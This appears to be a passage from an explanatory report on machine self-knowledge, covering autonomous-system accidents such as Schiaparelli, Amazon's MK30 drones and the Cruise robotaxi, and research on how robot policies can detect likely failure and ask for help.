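ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that engineers reproduced the behaviour by feeding the same wrong information into a simulation of the control system. This is strong evidence for the sequence of events, and it shows that simulation could have revealed the problem before launch if engineers had tried a long enough sensor saturation. They had no reason to expect one because their model of how the lander would move as its parachute opened was unrealistic. The wrong estimate in flight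 came partly from that modelling error.

According to ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the inquiry's job included making recommendations for the next ExoMars landing. Spaceflight Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks* reports that the investigators asked for more checks on that craft. They also concluded that the fast rotation was real, so an identical replacement sensor wouldn't have helped.

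### Two drones that switched off in the air

During a test of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones in Oregon on 16 December 2024, one drone cut power to its six propellers 66 m above the ground, according to *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 56 m. The drones' lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, had given false readings, and the software treated the drones as having landed.

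In its record *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Sources disagree about whether rain contributed. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain and that light rain was falling. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. With or without rain, the software update led to a wrong altitude reading and then a loss of power.

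The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in when it touched the ground. The MK30 had no prongs. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27 accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading would not have been enough, because neither prong would have been pushed in.

An Amazon spokesperson called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that a different system would have prevented an accident. The objection is fair against any claim that the older drone was safer overall, since mud could jam a prong and the MK30 differed in many other ways. But the spokesperson also said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, which supports the report that it had removed them. A contact switch would have been useful because it works on a different physical principle from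 lidar. A second lidar running the same software might have failed too, as two separate drones did within four minutes.

A drone can test whether it is on the ground without an extra sensor by reducing its thrust to 10% below its weight. On the ground, its accelerometer still reads 1 g. In the air, the accelerometer reads 0.9 g, and the drone drops about 12 cm in half a second. A gust could disturb the measurement, but the drone could repeat it before cutting power. If the motors stop at 66 m, the drone has less than four seconds to detect the mistake and restart them before it hits the ground.

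Amazon paused its drone flights and changed the software, although it said the crashes were not the main reason for the pause. It also describes a related problem in Arizona, where dust could interfere with an altitude sensor, and says this never caused a safety event in service. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, including those to altitude sensing, on 12 March 2025. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident.

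### A robotaxi that misjudged where it had hit someone

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on about 6 m with her underneath. The most detailed account is a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise included in a filing.

The first impact was probably unavoidable. To miss the woman, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 s before the collision. The car moved again because its software recorded a side impact when it had hit her with its front.

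Just before the collision, the car's lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software inferred from this incomplete track that she was beside the car. It treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it pulled the car over instead of making an emergency stop. Its failure to recognize her as a person didn't matter at this point, because it responded to any non-vehicle object as if it were a pedestrian.

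A second error also kept the car from staying where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a place to stop further along.

Signals that something was wrong began to arrive almost immediately:

| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 s | A front wheel runs over the pedestrian and the anti-lock brakes activate |
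| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again |
| 3.8 s | The traction control activates as her body resists the car's movement |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to its final stop |

A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because a check for faults in the car itself detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction.

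Anti-lock brakes and traction control also activate on slippery roads, so a car can't make an emergency stop every time they do. But their activation means much more just after a collision. Suppose the software rates a side impact as nine times as likely as a frontal one. Suppose also that the anti-lock brakes activate in half of frontal impacts with a pedestrian, but in only 1% of side impacts. Once they activate, the probability of a frontal impact is

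$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.01}\approx 85\%$$

These figures are invented, but they show how a weak signal can overturn a confident estimate. Here the signal arrived 1.6 s before the car started moving again.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reports that the updated software keeps a car stationary in similar cases. The car may then block a lane, which pulling over was meant to avoid.

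The evidence is limited because Exponent relied on documents, data and staff that Cruise provided, and Cruise blacked out much of the published version. Smith (2024) also notes that the law firm behind the main report had both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients. However, the timeline comes from recorded data and video, and some conclusions are unfavourable to Cruise, including Exponent's finding that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

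### Humanoids have a thinner record

In 2025, a Unitree H1, a 47 kg humanoid, thrashed violently during a test. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes its operator, Cix Liv, as explaining that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Another H1 had thrashed in a factory while hanging from a crane.

Liv's explanation is plausible. A policy that learned to balance on a floor relies on the floor pushing back. If the robot is hanging, a push with the foot doesn't correct the tilt as it would on the floor, so the policy may respond with larger and larger movements. Software could detect the missing load on the legs and keep the policy from starting until both feet carried weight. But this is one operator's account, without published data or an independent investigation, so it is much weaker evidence than the other cases.

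Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October 2026, and that the company had not commented. The video shows the damage, but not whether a wrong self-model, a weak part or a bad landing surface caused it.

### Why the evidence made no difference

In three of the four investigated cases, the machine already had evidence against the wrong estimate it acted on.

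| Machine | The action assumed that | Evidence against this | Why it made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | The satellite was rotating | Star trackers | The software rejected their data |
| Schiaparelli | The lander was at the surface | A height below ground | The software accepted an impossible value |
| MK30 drones | The drones had landed | Contact switches, on the older model | The newer model didn't have them |
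| Cruise car | The impact was on the side | Brakes, traction control and a side camera | The software didn't use them to revise the location |

An action that a machine can't undo needs stronger evidence than one it can. Let $p$ be the probability that the estimate is wrong, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong estimate, and $c$ the cost of waiting for another check. Acting immediately makes sense only if

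$$pL<c$$

Suppose a drone is worth $50,000 and another second of hovering costs $0.10. It should cut its motors only if the chance of a false landing signal is below two in a million. If its lidar gives a false signal once in 10,000 landings, the expected loss is $5 per landing, 50 times the cost of waiting. Also requiring a signal from a contact switch that fails once in 1,000 landings, for unrelated reasons, reduces the expected loss to half a cent.

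Waiting can also cause problems. A lander has limited fuel, and a car that stays where it is may block traffic. Cross-checks can cause false alarms, which is why Hitomi's designers kept noisy data out of its estimate. They could have kept that protection and still added an alarm for lasting disagreement, such as ten minutes of rejected star-tracker data. A few seconds of noise wouldn't have triggered it, but Hitomi's failure would have, because it lasted for hours.

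A drone accident in 2026 was an exception, because the error concerned the surroundings rather than the aircraft's own state. On 17 March, a Pyka Pelican Cargo, an autonomous cargo aircraft, hit a tree while landing in West Virginia. NTSB Reports' *March 17, 2026 · Pyka Pelican Cargo · N136ZP* (2026), from an independent archive of NTSB records, gives the probable cause as a wrong obstacle height in the mission plan. Staff had measured the treetops as 14 m above the runway. The planning software counted the 14 m from the ground under the trees, which was lower than the runway, so it placed the treetops too low. Staff had also missed a tree about 4.6 m taller than the rest.

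The aircraft had no sensor that could detect the tree. The NTSB says lidar or similar equipment could have detected it and called off the landing. Nothing in the agency's account suggests that the aircraft's estimate of its own position or condition was wrong, so checking its self-model more carefully wouldn't have prevented the crash.

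## Can a robot tell which tasks are beyond it?

A robot can have an accurate self-model of its shape, strength and balance and still fail to fold a shirt, because success also depends on its policy, the objects and the surroundings. Knowing which tasks it can do is the competence layer of a robot's self-knowledge, and robots can judge this only in part. Current methods are fairly good at recognizing tasks that a robot has hardly practised, but much worse at predicting which attempt at a familiar task will fail.

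Most recent work concerns vision-language-action (VLA) models, which carry out verbal instructions. *SAFE* (2025) puts their success rate at 80–90% on tasks from their training and 30–60% on new ones.

### Why the robot carries on regardless

A VLA model is trained to reproduce the movements that people demonstrated for each image and instruction. It therefore produces a movement for any input, however unfamiliar, and no demonstration teaches it to decline a task. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) warn that such models tend to move erratically in unfamiliar situations, when they should stop or ask for help.

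Many newer models also give no probability for their movements. They start from random numbers and gradually turn them into a movement. Repeating this with different random numbers shows how much the movements vary, but they can vary even when the model has learned the task well. If the people it learned from reached around a cup on the left as often as on the right, the model may go either way, and both are fine.

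Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how well this variation reveals failures when objects are in new positions. On one set of simulated tasks, a failed attempt showed more variation than a successful one 94% of the time. On another set the figure was 48%, no better than guessing. In one failure, the arm picked up a bowl correctly and then put it down where the plate had been during training.

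### A threshold from 99 examples

An early method for asking for help was KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. It works with robots that use a language model to choose their next step:

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence.
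3. The software removes every option whose confidence is below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, the method that also set the safety margins described earlier. People first label the right option in $N$ example situations. Each example gets the score

$$\kappa_i = 1-(\text{the model's confidence in the right option})$$

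For a target failure rate $\epsilon$, the software sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

With 99 examples and a target of 90% success, $k$ = 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25.

Someone might ask the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.50 and the metal one 0.38, the robot keeps both options and asks which one to use. If the scores are 0.80 and 0.12, it uses the plastic bowl without asking.

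The 90% comes from counting. If the new situation is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right option stays on the list. This works even when the model's confidence is a poor guide to which option is right, though the lists then get longer and the robot asks for help more often.

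The 90% is an average over all possible sets of 99 examples. For any one set, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% probability.

Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each of five steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the robot would complete all five only 59% of the time. KnowNo therefore scores a whole task by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option. In experiments, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives.

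The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. Suppose the robot moves to a kitchen with unfamiliar appliances, where the model's confidence in the right option is below 0.25 in 30% of situations. The right option then stays on the list only 70% of the time. The threshold is still 0.25, and the calculation does not show that anything has changed. Recalculating the threshold with labelled examples from the new kitchen would restore the guarantee.

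Even in the original kitchen, the guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step, so it doesn't cover failures such as dropping a bowl.

### Missed failures and needless requests

A conformal threshold limits only one kind of mistake, as *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) shows. The study used a VLA model that builds movements from small pieces called tokens, much as a language model builds sentences. The model gives each token a probability, so the researchers could calculate how uncertain the model was at each step. They also labelled the steps at which a real arm in a toy kitchen needed help.

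The researchers set a threshold to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help, and it missed about 18%. But only 32% of the robot's requests for help were necessary.

The researchers also trained a small network to read the whole sequence of token uncertainties instead of a single summary. It found 78% of the steps that needed help, and 80% of its requests were justified. Training it required a person to judge every step in the training data. A version trained only on whether each attempt succeeded didn't need those judgments, but it found fewer than one in five of the steps that needed help.

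Like Lee and Har, *SAFE* uses conformal prediction the other way round, to limit false alarms during successful attempts. Their thresholds therefore don't guarantee that the robot will catch any particular share of its failures.

### Signs of failure inside the network

*SAFE* looks for signs of failure in the numbers in the last layer of a VLA model, just before the model converts them into a movement. A second, much smaller network turns these numbers into a failure score. This network is trained on attempts that people have labelled as successes or failures.

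When the researchers plotted these internal numbers, failed attempts at different tasks fell in the same region, which suggests that a detector trained on some tasks can work on others. During one attempt, the numbers moved into that region when the robot dropped a pot.

In simulation, the detector gave a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one 78% of the time on tasks that were new to it. The best alternative did so 74% of the time, and methods based on token probabilities, developed for language models, did so only 54–62% of the time. The policy network therefore contained information about failure, even though the robot kept going.

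The detector adds less than a millisecond per decision, but it needs failed attempts as training data. For the tests on a real arm, the researchers collected 30 failed attempts at each of 13 tasks, or 390 in all. They don't know whether a detector trained on one robot would work on a robot with a different body.

Some alarms come too late to prevent harm. In two examples with the real arm, the detector raised the alarm after the robot had frozen or an object had slipped from its gripper. An alarm after a slip can still stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper.

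### Comparing two copies of a policy

Römer and colleagues fine-tune two copies of the same vision-language-action (VLA) model on the same data in different orders, then measure how much the copies disagree. This method doesn't require recorded failures.

Their score uses the way these models generate movements. The model starts with random numbers $x_0$ and changes them in ten small steps:

$$x_{s+0.1}=x_s+0.1\,v(x_s,o)$$

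Here $o$ is what the robot observes, including the instruction, and $s$ runs from 0 to 1. The velocity field $v$ determines the direction and size of each change. At $s=1$, the numbers describe a movement.

The velocity-field disagreement between copies 1 and 2 is

$$u=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{s}\frac{s}{1-s}\,\big\|v_1(x_s,o)-v_2(x_s,o)\big\|^2$$

averaged over several random starts and over the paths that both copies take. Both fields receive the same half-finished movement $x_s$. This matters because two copies that generate movements separately might go around a cup on different sides, even if they have learned the same thing.

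The factor $s/(1-s)$ gives late disagreement more weight. If the two fields differ by 0.2, the squared difference of 0.04 adds about 0.004 to the sum at $s$ = 0.1 but 0.36 at $s$ = 0.9. Römer and colleagues prove that, for exact velocity fields, the sum weighted this way measures how different the two distributions of movements are.

They tested the score as a failure alarm in simulation and on a real arm. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 72%, which was 8 percentage points higher than the best rival method. Guessing would give 50%. On the real arm, each decision took about 50% longer with two copies than with the original policy, and about two and a half times as long with four. Using four copies raised balanced accuracy on the arm from 73% to 78%.

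The score can also show where a robot needs more practice. The researchers requested demonstrations mainly for tasks with high disagreement, beginning with the positions where the copies disagreed most. They tested this on three real tasks, such as putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it, and gave partial credit for completed stages. After 150 demonstrations, average success was 47%, compared with 39% when the best rival method chose 150 demonstrations.

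Copies of one model can share an error and produce the same wrong movement, as ensembles did in the earlier tests. Lee and Har make small random changes to a single model and measure how much its movements vary, so they don't need to train a second copy. The method's balanced accuracy averaged 76% in simulation.

They also trained a real arm to pick up a green cup and then tested it with a black one. Their method reached 83%, but a simpler detector, which only measured how unfamiliar the input was, reached 91%. This test covered one task and 50 attempts.

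### A familiar task with an uncertain outcome

A high uncertainty score may mean only that the robot has had little practice at a task. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten simulated household tasks in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*. Velocity-field disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.75 with each task's failure rate. The number of demonstrations the policy had received for each task did at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82 with success.

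The disagreement score is still useful for tasks and scenes that are new to the robot, because there are no demonstrations of them to count. But it was nearly useless for comparing attempts at the same task. After some additional training, starting positions that led to failure scored higher than those that led to success in only 55% of comparisons. About 44% of the variation in success came from differences between repeated attempts from the same starting position, which no score calculated beforehand could predict.

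Prediction improved when Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the instruction, the images or the scene, and the figure for velocity-field disagreement rose to 75%. They also built two scores that need less computation and measure, inside a single network, how far an input lies from the training examples. These reached 76% and 79%, and the faster one took about a fiftieth of the computing time.

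Unfamiliar inputs aren't always harmful. Mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera without reducing success, while a completely black image from the same camera reduced success to zero. A robot that stopped for every unfamiliar input would stop for many inputs it could handle.

When the researchers shifted the reported position of the robot's hand by 3 cm, velocity-field disagreement was higher than normal only 62% of the time. A separate monitor that received only the robot's own state detected every shift. A score for the whole policy can thus miss an error in the sensor readings of the robot's body, so those readings are worth monitoring separately.

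### The price of stopping

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 10% of them. Its detector catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the successes:

| | Robot stops | Robot continues |
|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 90 | 10 |
| Would have succeeded | 90 | 810 |

Half of the 180 stops are needless. If the robot improves until it fails at only 1% of tasks, the same detector produces 9 justified stops and 99 needless ones. A more competent robot therefore needs a more accurate detector, or its supervisor may start to ignore the alarms.

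Real detectors are less accurate than this one. Römer and colleagues' score did not flag 81% of successes and had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. In 1,000 tasks with 100 failures, it would correctly stop the robot about 63 times and needlessly stop it 171 times.

Stopping at an alarm can be worthwhile even if some stops prove needless. In the first example, an alarm means a 50% chance of failure. If a stop takes two minutes of a person's time, stopping is worthwhile whenever a failure would take up more than four minutes.

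A Munich team that includes Römer has built a robot that stops when it is unsure and waits for help, according to idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026). A researcher then guides it through the movement, and the recording becomes new training data. Concentrating on uncertain situations reduced the amount of training by up to 20%. The robot stores what it learns in separate add-ons to its model, called adapters, so that new skills don't overwrite old ones. The announcement gives no rates for needless stops or missed failures, so it doesn't show how much safer the robot is.

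*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) bases the threshold on how often whole tasks fail. The method tries many thresholds on practice runs and keeps those with good evidence that the failure rate is within a limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and the robot fails in 12 of 100 runs. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 12 times or fewer only about 2.5% of the time. The method requires stronger evidence when it compares many thresholds. From those it keeps, it picks the one that leads to the fewest requests.

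In simulation, three VLA models requested expert help at 21%, 33% and 49% of their decisions on average, and their success rates rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. The timing of the requests mattered. The model that requested help most often succeeded in 72% of tasks, but in only 65.5% when it made the same number of requests at random.

On the longest tasks, that model asked for help at two thirds of its decisions and still succeeded only 43% of the time. A person who has to help that often might as well control the robot. The robot also stored the expert's corrections and used them in later decisions. Because this changed its behaviour, the researchers had to set a new threshold after every update.

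Asking for help benefits a robot only if the helper does the task better than the robot would. In Keller and colleagues' tests, the helper was a second policy with broader training. It succeeded 58% of the time with strongly reworded instructions, compared with 13% for the original policy. But when something hid most of the target object from the main camera, the helper's success rate was 9 percentage points lower than the original policy's.

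### When the limits are written down

An engineer can state in advance why some tasks are beyond a robot. In one test, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reproduces, the model's instructions state that each of its arms can carry 10 kg, that it must use both arms for objects between 10 and 20 kg, and that it can't lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to the pictured objects that meet these constraints.

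The test is part of ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Every model broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to combine the body's limits, physics and a picture. According to *ARC* (2026), the models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. These results date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that its model kept to the limits better when it reasoned before answering.

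A model can break a weight limit because it ignores the rule or because it misjudges the object's weight. Ordinary software can enforce the limit by comparing it with the object's weight, but only if that weight is available. A picture of a closed suitcase doesn't show how heavy it is, so the robot would have to measure the weight from its joint torques as it starts to lift.

General-purpose models also have trouble relating a robot's numerical data to its image. GPT-5.5, for example, had trouble matching joint angles to a visible body. It therefore makes sense for a language model to query a self-model for such calculations.

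### A body description that a language model can query

In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present KnowBody, a system that lets GPT-6 control a robot arm directly, without retraining. Its self-model starts with the arm's declared joints, separate measurements of its gripper and one recording of the arm putting bread in a basket. The self-model covers how hand movements shift the wrist camera's view, where the fingertips are and which poses the arm can reach. If the evidence doesn't cover a question, the software returns "unknown".

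Writing with a pen shows why this helps. The arm takes commands for the position of its hand, but the ink comes from the tip of the pen. If the tip should be at $x$, the hand has to go to

$$p=x-R\,r$$

where $r$ is the offset from hand to tip and $R$ is the hand's orientation. With the tip 12 cm below the hand, the hand must stop 12 cm above the paper. If the pen slips 2 cm up into the grip, the hand must stop at 10 cm. The software stores the pen's offset as a temporary fact about the current grip, separately from the permanent shape of the fingers. The arm with the unrecorded tool, described at the start, lacked exactly this kind of entry.

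KnowBody also checks whether the arm can reach a target and, separately, whether it can get there by a continuous movement. It can therefore recognize some tasks as geometrically impossible before the arm moves.

Lou and colleagues compared KnowBody with the same language model in Codex, OpenAI's standard software for running it as an agent. Each system made four attempts at each task:

| Task | KnowBody | Standard software |
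|---|---|---|
| Put a toy duck in a box | 4 | 1 |
| Push an apple onto white paper | 3 | 2 |
| Write a digit | 3 | 1 |
| Pour water into a bottle | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 of 16 (75%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, though four attempts are too few to compare individual tasks. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the self-model, because KnowBody differs from the standard software in other ways, such as using a separate check to decide whether a task is complete.

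A vision-language-action (VLA) model trained on data from the same type of arm put the duck in the box in 19 of 20 attempts. It succeeded with the apple in only 2 of 20 attempts and never managed to write or pour. A robot that judged its overall ability by the duck task would greatly overestimate how well it could do the others.

When KnowBody revises its self-model, it rechecks any lessons that depended on the old version. Suppose it has learned that a grasp fails when the fingertips stop more than 3 cm from an object, but then finds that the fingers are 1 cm longer than recorded. A gap recorded as 3 cm was really 2 cm. The software recalculates the rule from the original recordings and doesn't use it again until new evidence supports it.

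With this learning switched on, the model needed 29–53% fewer decisions for its fifth success at a task than for its first, not counting failed attempts. All four tasks were possible for the arm, so the experiment can't show whether KnowBody would reject an impossible one.

### Language models without a body

Language models have a similar weakness. Ren and colleagues note that these models tend to give plausible but wrong answers with confidence. Karli and colleagues cite work that improved summaries and translations by withholding a language model's output when the model had assigned its own words a low probability. But a low error rate isn't enough to show good self-assessment, since a model that declined every request would never be wrong.

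Some methods work with or without a body. KnowNo sets its threshold using only confidence scores and labelled examples. *SAFE* resembles detectors that use a language model's internal signals to tell true answers from invented ones. The arithmetic of false alarms is also the same for a robot and a chatbot.

A chatbot that declines a question leaves everything as it was, but the robot with the pan of hot oil can't stop midway without leaving the task half done. A software agent that stops while moving a company's files has a similar problem, so it too needs to judge the whole task before starting.

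A robot can measure some of its limits directly, for instance by starting to lift a suitcase, while a language model has no comparable test for whether it remembers an obscure fact correctly. But a coding agent can attempt a task many times on a copy of the files and count its successes. A robot that might drop a glass can't practise as freely, so it has to learn much of what it can't do from simulation, other people's recordings and a small number of real failures.
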